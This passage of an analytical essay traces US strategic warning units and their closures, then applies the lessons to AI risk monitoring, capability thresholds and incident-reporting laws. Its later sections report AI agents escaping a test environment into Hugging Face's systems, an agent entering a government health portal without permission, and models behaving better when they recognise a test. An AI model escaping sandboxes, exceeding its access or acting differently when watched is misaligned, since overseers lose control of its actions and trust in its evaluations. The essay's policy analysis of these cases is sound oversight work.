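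Leaders also reacted differently to the same warnings. The White House acted, while Kyiv played down the danger for weeks and several European governments doubted that Putin would invade. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the classing of warnings as simply successes or failures, and these warnings were partly both. The agencies were right about the attack, but they wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had made the opposite mistake in Iraq in 2014 and Afghanistan in 2021, where they overestimated how long the armies would hold out. Analysts who each follow one country may not notice that their colleagues keep misjudging armies' will to fight. A small staff covering the whole world might have noticed, although this is easy to say in hindsight.

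None of these cases isolates the effect of abolishing the post. Clapper's managers, his staff cuts and the Defense Warning Network all came within about two years of the abolition and could have caused any change in performance. The threats, sources and presidents also changed. The post existed at the time of the September 2001 attacks and in 2002, when the agencies produced their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, so having it did not always prevent intelligence failures.

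Surprises are also far too rare for a count of them to show whether a unit helps. In the invented example, a unit that did not make line analysts relax raised the share of threats caught from 60 to 72 per cent. That would be a valuable improvement, but to have a good chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 240 threats from before the change and 240 from after it. The agencies could learn more from their own files, by checking which office first raised each threat and how long the others took to follow.

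## What keeps a standing unit alive

The NIO for Warning post lasted about 33 years, longer than any other American warning body so far. The Strategic Warning Staff lasted less than eight years. The table compares the bodies described so far with two offices that looked decades ahead, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group. Neither issued warnings, but both had to justify themselves in years when nothing they studied had happened. The "patron" is the official whose support a body most needed, which is partly a judgement.

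| Body | Years | Legal basis | Patron | Staff | Regular product | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee and National Indications Center | 1950–1975 | Interagency charter | Heads of the agencies | 25 at the Center | Weekly report | Replaced after critical studies |
| Strategic Warning Staff | 1975–1982 | DCI's directive | DCI | Places for 10, later 12 | Monthly report | Replaced by a staff under the NIO |
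| NIO for Warning | 1978–2011 | DCI's directive | DCI, then DNI | 2 in 1981, 6 or 7 in 2009 | Warnings as needed | Abolished, official reason unclear |
| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Since the 1973 war | Army arrangement | Head of military intelligence | A handful by 2023 | Opposing papers | No closure reported |
| CIA Red Cell | Since 2001 | CIA director's decision | CIA director | 6 or 7 at first | Short contrarian papers | No closure reported |
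| Defense Warning Network | Since 2012 | Defense Department directive | Defence intelligence chiefs | Spread over many organisations | Watch conditions | No closure reported |
| Office of Net Assessment | 1973–2025, then a smaller office | Defense Department directive | Secretary of Defense | About 12 | Classified long-range studies | Closed by the secretary, later restored at a lower level |
| Strategic Futures Group | Closed in 2025 | No separate law known, but the law requires its parent council | Council chair and DNI | Not public | *Global Trends*, about every four years | Closed by the DNI, who alleged political bias |

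Too many false alarms do not appear among the known reasons for closure, though they may have mattered in 2011.

All five closures came within two years of the arrival of a new intelligence chief or defence secretary. William Colby had run American intelligence for 18 months when the Watch Committee ended, and William Casey for 21 months when the Strategic Warning Staff ended. James Clapper had been DNI for at most 17 months when the NIO post disappeared. The two closures of 2025 came even sooner after an arrival. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these posts change hands so often that a little over half of the whole period falls within two years of an arrival. All five closures would fall there by chance about 5 per cent of the time, and I chose the two-year window after seeing the dates, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The pattern is still consistent with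 the histories of the two long-range offices.

### The Office of Net Assessment

A net assessment compares American forces with those of a possible enemy, including how each side is changing, to find threats and opportunities early. In an essay for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the Office of Net Assessment, traces the office to an agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then the Secretary of Defense. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, served under 12 secretaries. He held the post from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, according to the Department of Defense's list of officials (2026).

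*RMA Update*, Marshall's May 1994 memorandum from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes the office's work on the hypothesis that warfare would go through a revolution over the next two or three decades. The office had written a first assessment in July 1992 and was now improving its weak parts. It paid for histories of how armed forces had adopted major innovations in the 1920s and 1930s, and held three-day meetings with each of the services to hear their plans. Marshall noticed that people disliked the word "revolution" for something that takes 20 years. He answered that tanks and bombers had also taken years to develop, and that the size and character of the change made it revolutionary. He was more worried that nobody could yet describe the new kind of warfare, whereas advocates of tanks and air power had been able to describe theirs by the early 1920s.

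The Office of Net Assessment survived a round of budget cuts in late 2013. In January 2014 a Republican congressman and three senators from both parties introduced bills requiring the Pentagon to keep it as an independent office, as Intelligence Community News' *Bill to require independent Office of Net Assessment in Pentagon introduced* (2014) reported. The Senate bill died a year later, according to BillTrack50's *US S1906* (2014). Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, became director in May 2015. Ashton Carter, then Secretary of Defense, wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the office's long studies.

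On 7 February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, questioning whether the Office of Net Assessment was still necessary. He asked about its net assessments since 2007 and its contracts over the previous ten years, and complained of "financial waste". On 13 March Hegseth ordered the office closed. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), under Hegseth's memo civilian staff would move to other jobs in the department, military staff would return to their services, and the Pentagon would cancel the office's research contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office around Hegseth's priorities.

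The Pentagon said it was closing the Office of Net Assessment so that resources could go to "the most pressing national security challenges". It also claimed that the closure would save more than $20 million a year, The Independent reported. That is about one dollar in 40,000 of the defence budget, so the saving can hardly have been the main motive. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (Yang, 2025) argues that the motive was partly political, citing a message the Pentagon posted the next day. The request for a plan to rebuild the office suggests that Hegseth objected more to the office he had inherited than to having one.

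He restored it in October 2025, at a lower rank and with a smaller budget. In June 2026 the department's historians still listed the directorship under "Former and Disestablished Positions", without mentioning the restoration. That part of the list also covers posts that have lost rank, so the listing is consistent with the restoration. The office therefore appears to exist in a reduced form in late 2026, but little is public about what it now does.

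### The Strategic Futures Group

The Strategic Futures Group was responsible for *Global Trends*, a public report that the National Intelligence Council had issued about every four years since 1997, usually near the start of a presidential term. The report looked 15 to 20 years ahead. It started with slow forces such as ageing populations and climate change, drew on consultations with people outside government, and then set out scenarios. The 2008 edition described a pandemic of a new respiratory disease, probably starting somewhere like China or South-East Asia, where many people live close to animals.

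In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced large cuts to her office, which included the Strategic Futures Group. Gabbard's office said that a draft of the next *Global Trends* had broken the agencies' analytic standards and pursued a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Outsiders can't judge that charge without the draft. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025) does not mention the group in its summary of the changes, which included closing three centres and cutting staff by more than 40 per cent.

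There has been no public sign of a successor, and conditions for creating one have not been good. In June 2026 an acting DNI removed roughly 50 more people in under a week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*).

### Living on and being heard

A unit can survive, keeping its staff and its task, without influencing anyone's decisions. Israel's devil's advocate unit had survived for almost 50 years by September 2023, and its notes still reached everyone who mattered, but none of them seems to have acted on its warnings about Hamas. The NIO for Warning is closer to a case of influence without survival. Officials praised its work in 1992 as ahead of events, and the post was still abolished 19 years later, though opinions may have changed by then.

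A unit's influence can change greatly while the unit itself survives, as the Office of Net Assessment shows. According to a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and his relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall, then the director, in the early 2000s. Some of the office's papers had only one or two readers, which may be enough for an office that advises the Secretary of Defense if he is one of them.

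Most of the evidence that warning units have influence is testimony from readers, such as the CIA directors who praised the Red Cell. This evidence is weak because praise is easy to give and people are polite about work written for them.

Access is better evidence, because senior people have little time to spare. By this measure, Marshall was doing well in 1994. His office chaired one of five task forces supporting a steering group on the military revolution, and at the group's first meeting the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, asked what the revolution would mean for how the Pentagon spent its money. Marshall's memorandum offers only "some thoughts" in reply. The right test of influence is whether the office's work changed Pentagon spending. Strong evidence would be Pentagon records crediting the office's assessment for a decision to cut one programme and start another.

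It is very hard to find decisions that a unit demonstrably changed. CNAS credits the Office of Net Assessment with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early and with reshaping American strategy. The first claim can be checked against dated papers, but the second is hard to verify because other people were also worried about China and the strategy might have changed without the office. The clearest case in this history is still the Kuwait scenario of 1989, which came from ordinary DIA analysts.

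### Five possible supports

A law seems the obvious protection for a standing unit. *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026) opens by citing the statute that requires it, and the DNI has continued to publish this yearly report through the upheaval. The National Intelligence Council, which also has a basis in law, survived the 2025 cuts and took over the core work of the three closed centres, but its Strategic Futures Group was closed. The Office of Net Assessment was based on a department directive, and the Pentagon's historians record that Hegseth closed it "by administrative action".

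But Congress can require an office without making it effective. It requires the Pentagon to have an independent office overseeing weapons tests (DOT&E), yet Hegseth cut that office's staff in May 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025). Government auditors later found that the changes had "reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee" testing, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which opposed the cuts. One of the centres Gabbard eliminated descended from the weapons-proliferation centre in the 2004 intelligence reform act. Congress can also stop funding an office it created, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had established by law in 1972.

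A law may also protect a report without protecting the unit that writes it. The U.S. Code (2011) required the Secretary of Defense to send Congress a net assessment every year, but any office could write it. The DNI's threat report survives, but it looks mainly one year ahead, so it does not replace *Global Trends*.

A senior patron can help a unit much faster than a statute can. George Tenet had the Red Cell working the morning after he asked for it. But patrons leave, and the Alert Memoranda stopped for more than two years after Colby's departure, although nobody had cancelled them. A patron can also lose interest while still in office. Rumsfeld set up an Office of Force Transformation in 2001, reporting directly to him, and the Pentagon dissolved it in October 2006 while he was still secretary.

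Marshall's 41 years as director suggest that a director can partly free a unit from this dependence by earning a reputation that carries over from one secretary to the next. That protection ends when the director retires. The Office of Net Assessment lasted another ten years under his successor, but it no longer had a director whom politicians were nervous about removing.

A product that is useful in quiet years gives readers a reason to keep funding the unit. The Watch Committee published weekly for most of its 24 years, and Marshall's studies were worth reading whether or not a war followed. An Alert Memorandum has no such use in a calm month. But a regular product soon becomes routine, and when the Watch Committee ended, critics said it had never changed its ways. A public product also risks giving offence. *Global Trends* arrived near the start of a presidential term, when a new team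 was most likely both to read it and to be offended by it.

Grassley's letter suggests a different weakness in the Office of Net Assessment. If a senior senator has to ask what the office has produced since 2007, its secret papers, however good, are not protecting it in Congress.

Working closely with line analysts helps a unit find out what is happening. I suspect this improves its warnings but does little to help it survive. The 1981 memorandum did cite the Strategic Warning Staff's distance from the NIOs as a reason to abolish it, but the Office of Net Assessment lasted half a century outside the intelligence agencies, and the Red Cell has kept its distance from colleagues since 2001. Working closely with everyone also makes a unit easy to absorb. When regional managers took over the NIO for Warning's work in 2011, they could plausibly say that they already did most of it.

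Regular outside review could give a unit a record to show a new chief. Without such a record, Hegseth had a senator's complaint and presumably the office's own defence. Review also needs a patron, since Gates's six-monthly review of warnings came with a procedure that languished after he left. It can end badly for the unit too, as studies of the Watch Committee eventually led to its replacement. That may have been the right result, because a review that could only recommend more staff would convince nobody. Reviewers tend to count what is easy to count, so a unit that produced three excellent papers in a year may look worse than one that produced 50.

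None of the five distinguishes the units that survived from those that did not. The Red Cell has no statute of its own, no known outside review and deliberately poor relations with line analysts, but it has a patron who can protect it, a product that does not depend on events, and a very small budget. The Office of Net Assessment also had these three advantages until a new patron arrived.

### Current work and the time it takes

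Many units deal with quiet years by taking on current work. Officials get help with this week's questions and come to know the staff, which makes them more likely to listen when the staff have a real warning. This work leaves the staff less time for strategic warning.

Suppose a unit has six analysts who each work 220 days a year, or 1,320 days in total. If officials request three papers a month and each takes 20 days, the papers use 720 days a year and leave 600 to search for surprises. If officials like the papers and start requesting five a month, the papers use 1,200 days and leave 120, about half of one analyst's year. The unit then has more readers than ever but has almost stopped searching for surprises, which is its purpose, and nobody will notice until a surprise comes, or perhaps even afterward.

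A unit that does current work also has to justify being separate, because line analysts already do that work and usually know more. The Office of Net Assessment shifted somewhat towards near-term threats after 2015. When Hegseth closed it ten years later, the accompanying statement was about focusing on pressing challenges. The shift clearly did not save the office, though it may not have gone far enough for Hegseth.

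Marshall's partial solution was to use his research budget of roughly $20 million to pay outside scholars to spend a year on a question while his staff of a dozen dealt with the secretary. But the contracts made the office vulnerable, and Grassley attacked them. A cheaper method is to choose current work that also serves the long-term task. The analysts behind the Kuwait scenario did this, since Central Command had to plan an exercise anyway. A chief could also forbid some of the staff to take requests, but the rule would last only as long as the chief was willing to disappoint important people.

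### How far the comparison goes

Eight bodies are too few to test five supports. If each support is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and most have no example. The cases also overlap, since the NIO for Warning supervised the Strategic Warning Staff and then replaced it. Two of the three bodies with no reported closure are largely secret, so they may have shrunk or changed their task without outsiders knowing.

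The witnesses are not neutral either. Grabo, Patton, McCarthy and Knight all worked in warning, and Krepinevich worked for Marshall. In September 2026, a former co-chief of the Red Cell and a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council were among those who drew lessons from the unit in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World*. Such people know things that nobody else does, but they would naturally like their old offices to have mattered. The officials who close a unit have the opposite interest and usually write much less about it. There may also be fewer insiders' accounts in future, because the cuts of August 2025 included closing the National Intelligence University, where Gentry and Gordon had taught their course on warning.

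## Warning units for AI risk

In October 2026, President Trump asked a new DNI, Jay Clayton, to lead an AI task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. The DNI's office had closed the Strategic Futures Group 14 months earlier. The task force is the closest thing the United States has to an intelligence office that watches for danger from AI. Two government testing institutes and the AI companies do most of the daily work of watching for it.

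### Who keeps watch

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but is not a regulator. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and for weak safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that leading models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Later readers can use the report as a baseline for judging what has changed.

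The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was founded in the same period and got its current name in June 2025. CAISI tests models for national security risks, but the Commerce Secretary also asked it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. An office with both jobs may hesitate to raise an alarm about an American product.

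| Who watches | Access to models | Who receives the alarm | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, often before release | British officials, the developer, sometimes the public | No |
| CAISI | Agreements with developers | The Commerce Department, other agencies, the developer | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Mainly what companies report | The President and his chief of staff | No law requires it, though officials have threatened companies |
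| AI companies, through capability thresholds | Complete, for their own models | The company's leaders and board | The company has promised to |

The American arrangements are still changing. In July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating models before release. But Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that outsiders did not know the exact review process, what counted as a frontier model, or whether the framework was really voluntary.

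Both institutes mostly do what Kenneth Knight called a stakeout. They test models that a few known companies have handed over, so they may miss dangers that arise elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more worrying than the incidents at the large companies.

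The Super Intelligence Force has better access to leaders than the old warning units did. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

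But the task force has no statutory authority, and it is not yet a standing body, because its charter gives it 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Of the five supports discussed for other units, the only one it clearly has is a powerful patron. To influence the companies, it relies on a voluntary accord, in which six of them agreed in September to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and on threats. Michael has vowed to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

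### Capability thresholds as indicators

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised to add safeguards when a model reaches one. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal safety group reviews the tests and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

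Such a threshold resembles an indicator because people choose it in advance and then watch for it. It also comes with a planned response, which the Watch Committee's lists never had. When analysts reported in August 1968 that Soviet forces were ready to enter Czechoslovakia, President Johnson had no rule for what to do next.

The August 1968 report also illustrates a limit of thresholds, which describe what a model could do but give little indication of whether anyone will use it that way or whether the model will act on its own. A threshold also becomes less informative once every leading model has passed it, just as the Soviet squadron's presence in the Mediterranean became less informative once it was constant.

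Measuring the capability is hard too. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment that it described as part of an early warning system for biological threats. It gave 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students tasks related to making a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result could mean that the model was harmless, or that the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

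In May 2025, Anthropic faced this kind of doubt and applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. This was sensible if the safeguards imposed a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

The larger difficulty is that each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and pays for the response. It is as if Great Frusina kept the list of its own war indicators and told Washington how many had appeared. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cyber threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were then preparing to sell shares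 to the public. The limits on Astra may have been adequate, but investors had a stake in that judgment and outsiders had little means of checking it.

### From Clarke and Eddy to the bills of 2026

Richard Clarke, who had run the 1998 exercise about a business jet full of explosives, published *Warnings* with R. P. Eddy in 2017. The first half of the book describes experts whose warnings leaders ignored, including Charles Allen before the invasion of Kuwait. Clarke and Eddy then drew up a checklist for recognising such people. It covers the warning, the person giving it, the critics and the officials who have to decide. In the second half, they applied the checklist to warnings that were unresolved in 2017. For AI, they chose the warning of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape human control.

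One proposal is a small National Warning Office in the White House. It would look for credible experts with alarming evidence, including people outside government, and make sure somebody examined their claims. The Watch Committee, by contrast, started from a list of an adversary's likely steps. The proposed approach suits AI better than surprise attacks, because many of the people who understand the danger of AI work in companies and universities and can speak publicly.

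The book's checklist is weak because it was drawn from people who had turned out to be right, so it cannot show how many equally qualified experts gave similar warnings and were wrong. One of the book's examples, the analyst Meredith Whitney, foresaw trouble at the banks before the 2008 crisis. In 2010 she predicted a wave of defaults by American cities and states, which did not happen. An office that listened to her because of the first warning would have taken the second too seriously.

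Later proposals focus on getting evidence from the companies. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that developers report dangerous capabilities to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to agencies able to prepare defences. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expects the companies to form a self-regulatory body. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that nobody will trust six companies to define safety, choose the measurements and judge the results. He wants a national laboratory or similar centre to help security officials decide what to measure. Jack Davis similarly suggested in 2003 that policy officials help choose indicators.

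*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress as of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

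No American warning unit has had powers like these. Intelligence officers can only warn the people who make the decisions, which is why so many of their warnings have led to nothing. An office that can halt a release doesn't have to persuade anyone, but each false alarm would cost a company a great deal of money, and the company would complain to Congress. Those complaints could make the office as cautious as the Watch Committee was.

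### The cryptography alarm of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The warning had already reached the public in pieces before the statement was published.

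| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes attacks found with an earlier model on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES |
| "In recent months" | The two companies find the new weaknesses and report them to the US government |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a separate, theoretical attack on standards designed to resist quantum computers, which outside cryptographers call impractical |
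| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) calls for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, and eight technology companies back it |
| 2 December | The NSA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 5 December | The companies confirm that the government was referring to their findings |

Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported the encryption flaws their models found to the US government and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement mentions no other outside recipient. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agencies had no commercial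 stake in the claim, but their notice cited the companies' own disclosures.

The NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. This was compatible with the joint notice of the same day, although The Rupture Brief reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The NSA was giving strategic warning, so that people would replace vulnerable encryption in time, and the joint notice was saying that there was no tactical warning to give. Few readers had this distinction in mind. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by Saturday a US official was telling reporters that "Bank accounts are not being drained".

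In July 1990, the NIO for Warning and the Defense Intelligence Agency also issued conflicting documents on the same day. They actually disagreed about Iraq, whereas in 2026 one editor with authority over both notices could probably have prevented the confusion.

The response requested in the warning was fairly easy to justify because it meant doing planned work sooner. Governments and companies were already moving to new encryption because a future quantum computer could break the old kind, and the main American target was 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA can press operators of the most sensitive government networks to hurry, but a hospital or a bank may decide to wait. Waiting carries a hidden risk, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

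The companies have not named the affected algorithms or said how much computing power an attack would need. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the report was. The Rupture Brief points out that the companies have not said whether the flaws affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's transaction signatures.

Secrecy about the method is reasonable while systems remain exposed, but it makes the alarm hard to judge. A cryptographer's post about the July results, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can easily verify a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. A subtle speed-up needs a formal proof, and experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right question. In December the companies published no method, so outsiders could make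 neither check.

If the new encryption is in place before anyone exploits the flaws, the feared attacks will never happen and some people will call the warning hype. But unlike most strategic warnings, this one contains a claim that cryptographers can check when the details are published.

### Where the comparison with intelligence breaks down

Analysts who watch foreign armies have to allow for an adversary who hides his preparations. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model's written reasoning shows that it has recognised a scenario as a possible test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that the test catches such a model 80 per cent of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If the test catches such a model only 20 per cent of the time when the model recognises it, a clean result lowers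 the chance only to about 8 per cent, so the evaluator learns very little.

A model that behaves better in an obvious test only partly resembles Sadat hiding his preparations for war in 1973. Sadat hid them because he meant to attack, whereas the model may have no plan at all. Evaluators can also run a model thousands of times, change one detail of the scenario and examine the model's internal workings, but Israeli analysts could not rerun the events of 1973.

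Another difference is that many events partly confirm AI warnings. During a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent also accessed an Australian government portal for health statistics without permission. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents.

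A steady supply of cases could protect a monitor's credibility, a protection the NIO for Warning never had. Suppose a good monitor's alarms come true one time in three, and a guesser's one time in ten. A leader who first thinks a monitor is equally likely to be good or a guesser, then sees four of its 12 alarms come true, should end up about 92 per cent sure that it is good. Confidence in the invented war-warning unit fell to 31 per cent after its 12 alarms, through no fault of its own.

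That calculation assumes that people who are good at predicting small incidents are also good at predicting large ones, which may not be true. Someone who predicts escapes from test environments very well might still be wrong about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Frequent incidents can also make people relax, as they seem to have done in Israel before the October 2023 attack. An official who has read reports of 20 AI agents doing something forbidden without lasting harm may assume that the twenty-first will do no lasting harm either.

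The most important difference is who holds the evidence. The United States photographed Soviet bases from above without permission, but a government learns almost everything it knows about an unreleased model from the company that built it. The company may not know much either until it investigates. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face breach, developers searched their records and found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

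Commercial interest can lead a company to overstate or understate risks. It may publicize an alarming result because it makes the product look powerful, or play down an embarrassing incident that could frighten customers. A warning unit therefore can't safely correct for the bias by discounting whatever companies say, and would do better to find out which tests they ran but did not report.

### Have AI warnings cried wolf?

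In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, and held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who think AI warnings are exaggerated have cited the episode ever since.

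OpenAI's warning was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. Two recent Brown University graduates built and published a model of the same size in August 2019, and no wave of misuse followed, so OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of harm. Some damage from their model might have gone unnoticed, but a large effect would have been hard to miss.

OpenAI's defenders reply that the company said at the time that it was unsure of its decision and wanted to start a discussion about when to publish. The decision delayed a research model by nine months, and later models did make convincing spam and impersonation cheap to produce. This is a good defence of the precaution but a weaker one of the warning, because "a later model will do this" can excuse almost any early alarm.

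The charge of crying wolf also treats many different people as a single source. The people who signed an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and no catastrophe followed in those six months, but the signatories had not predicted one by then. Most of them were not the people who had held back GPT-2. A leader deciding whom to trust should keep a separate record for each source, as he would for the CIA and the DIA.

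Some warnings made in 2026 are barely specific enough to test. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI-powered cyber attacks, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach showed that AI agents could get into a technology company's systems, but those agents belonged to a developer running a test, while the letter was about hostile attackers and targets such as hospitals and water plants.

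A deadline of "months" can always be pushed back. If the agencies had given, say, a 40 per cent chance that an AI-run attack would close a hospital by June 2027, readers could check next summer whether one had, and they would know whether to be surprised if none had.

### Duties to report and duties to answer

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the main deadlines. Like Gates's 1992 procedure, both laws set out a written duty, but they place it on developers.

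| | Gates's procedure, 1992 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | A warning about a future event | An incident | An incident |
| Who has to write | The agencies that receive the warning | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | Set case by case, by urgency | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the document | The NIO for Warning, then the DCI | The state's emergency services office | The state's financial regulator |
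| What has to happen next | The DCI decides whether to warn policymakers | No required reply to the developer's report | No required reply to the developer's report |

Gates could assume that the government already had the evidence and that his problem was getting people to react to it. The states have to obtain the evidence first, so it makes sense for them to start with the developer. They have done less to ensure that anyone acts on it. California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, a little like the six-monthly review Gates ordered, but it can do so even if nobody has acted on the reports.

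A high threshold can also keep a serious incident out of the system. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the level for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach probably fell outside the law's definitions, which cover, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that dangerously deceives its developer outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the breach began in an evaluation. A warning officer would still want to hear about an incident in which nobody was hurt.

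OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent outside investigation. GovAI, a research organisation, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several places already had reporting laws. Australia plans to go further after the breach of its health portal. In November, its government announced that it would create a dedicated regulator and require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations, with legislation expected in early 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*).

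The California law requires large developers to regularly send the emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is the closest either state comes to requiring strategic warning, and a duty for the office to reply would be a good addition. If a summary described a serious new risk, the law could give the office, say, 30 days to state whether it agreed, what it had asked the company to do and which federal agency it had told.
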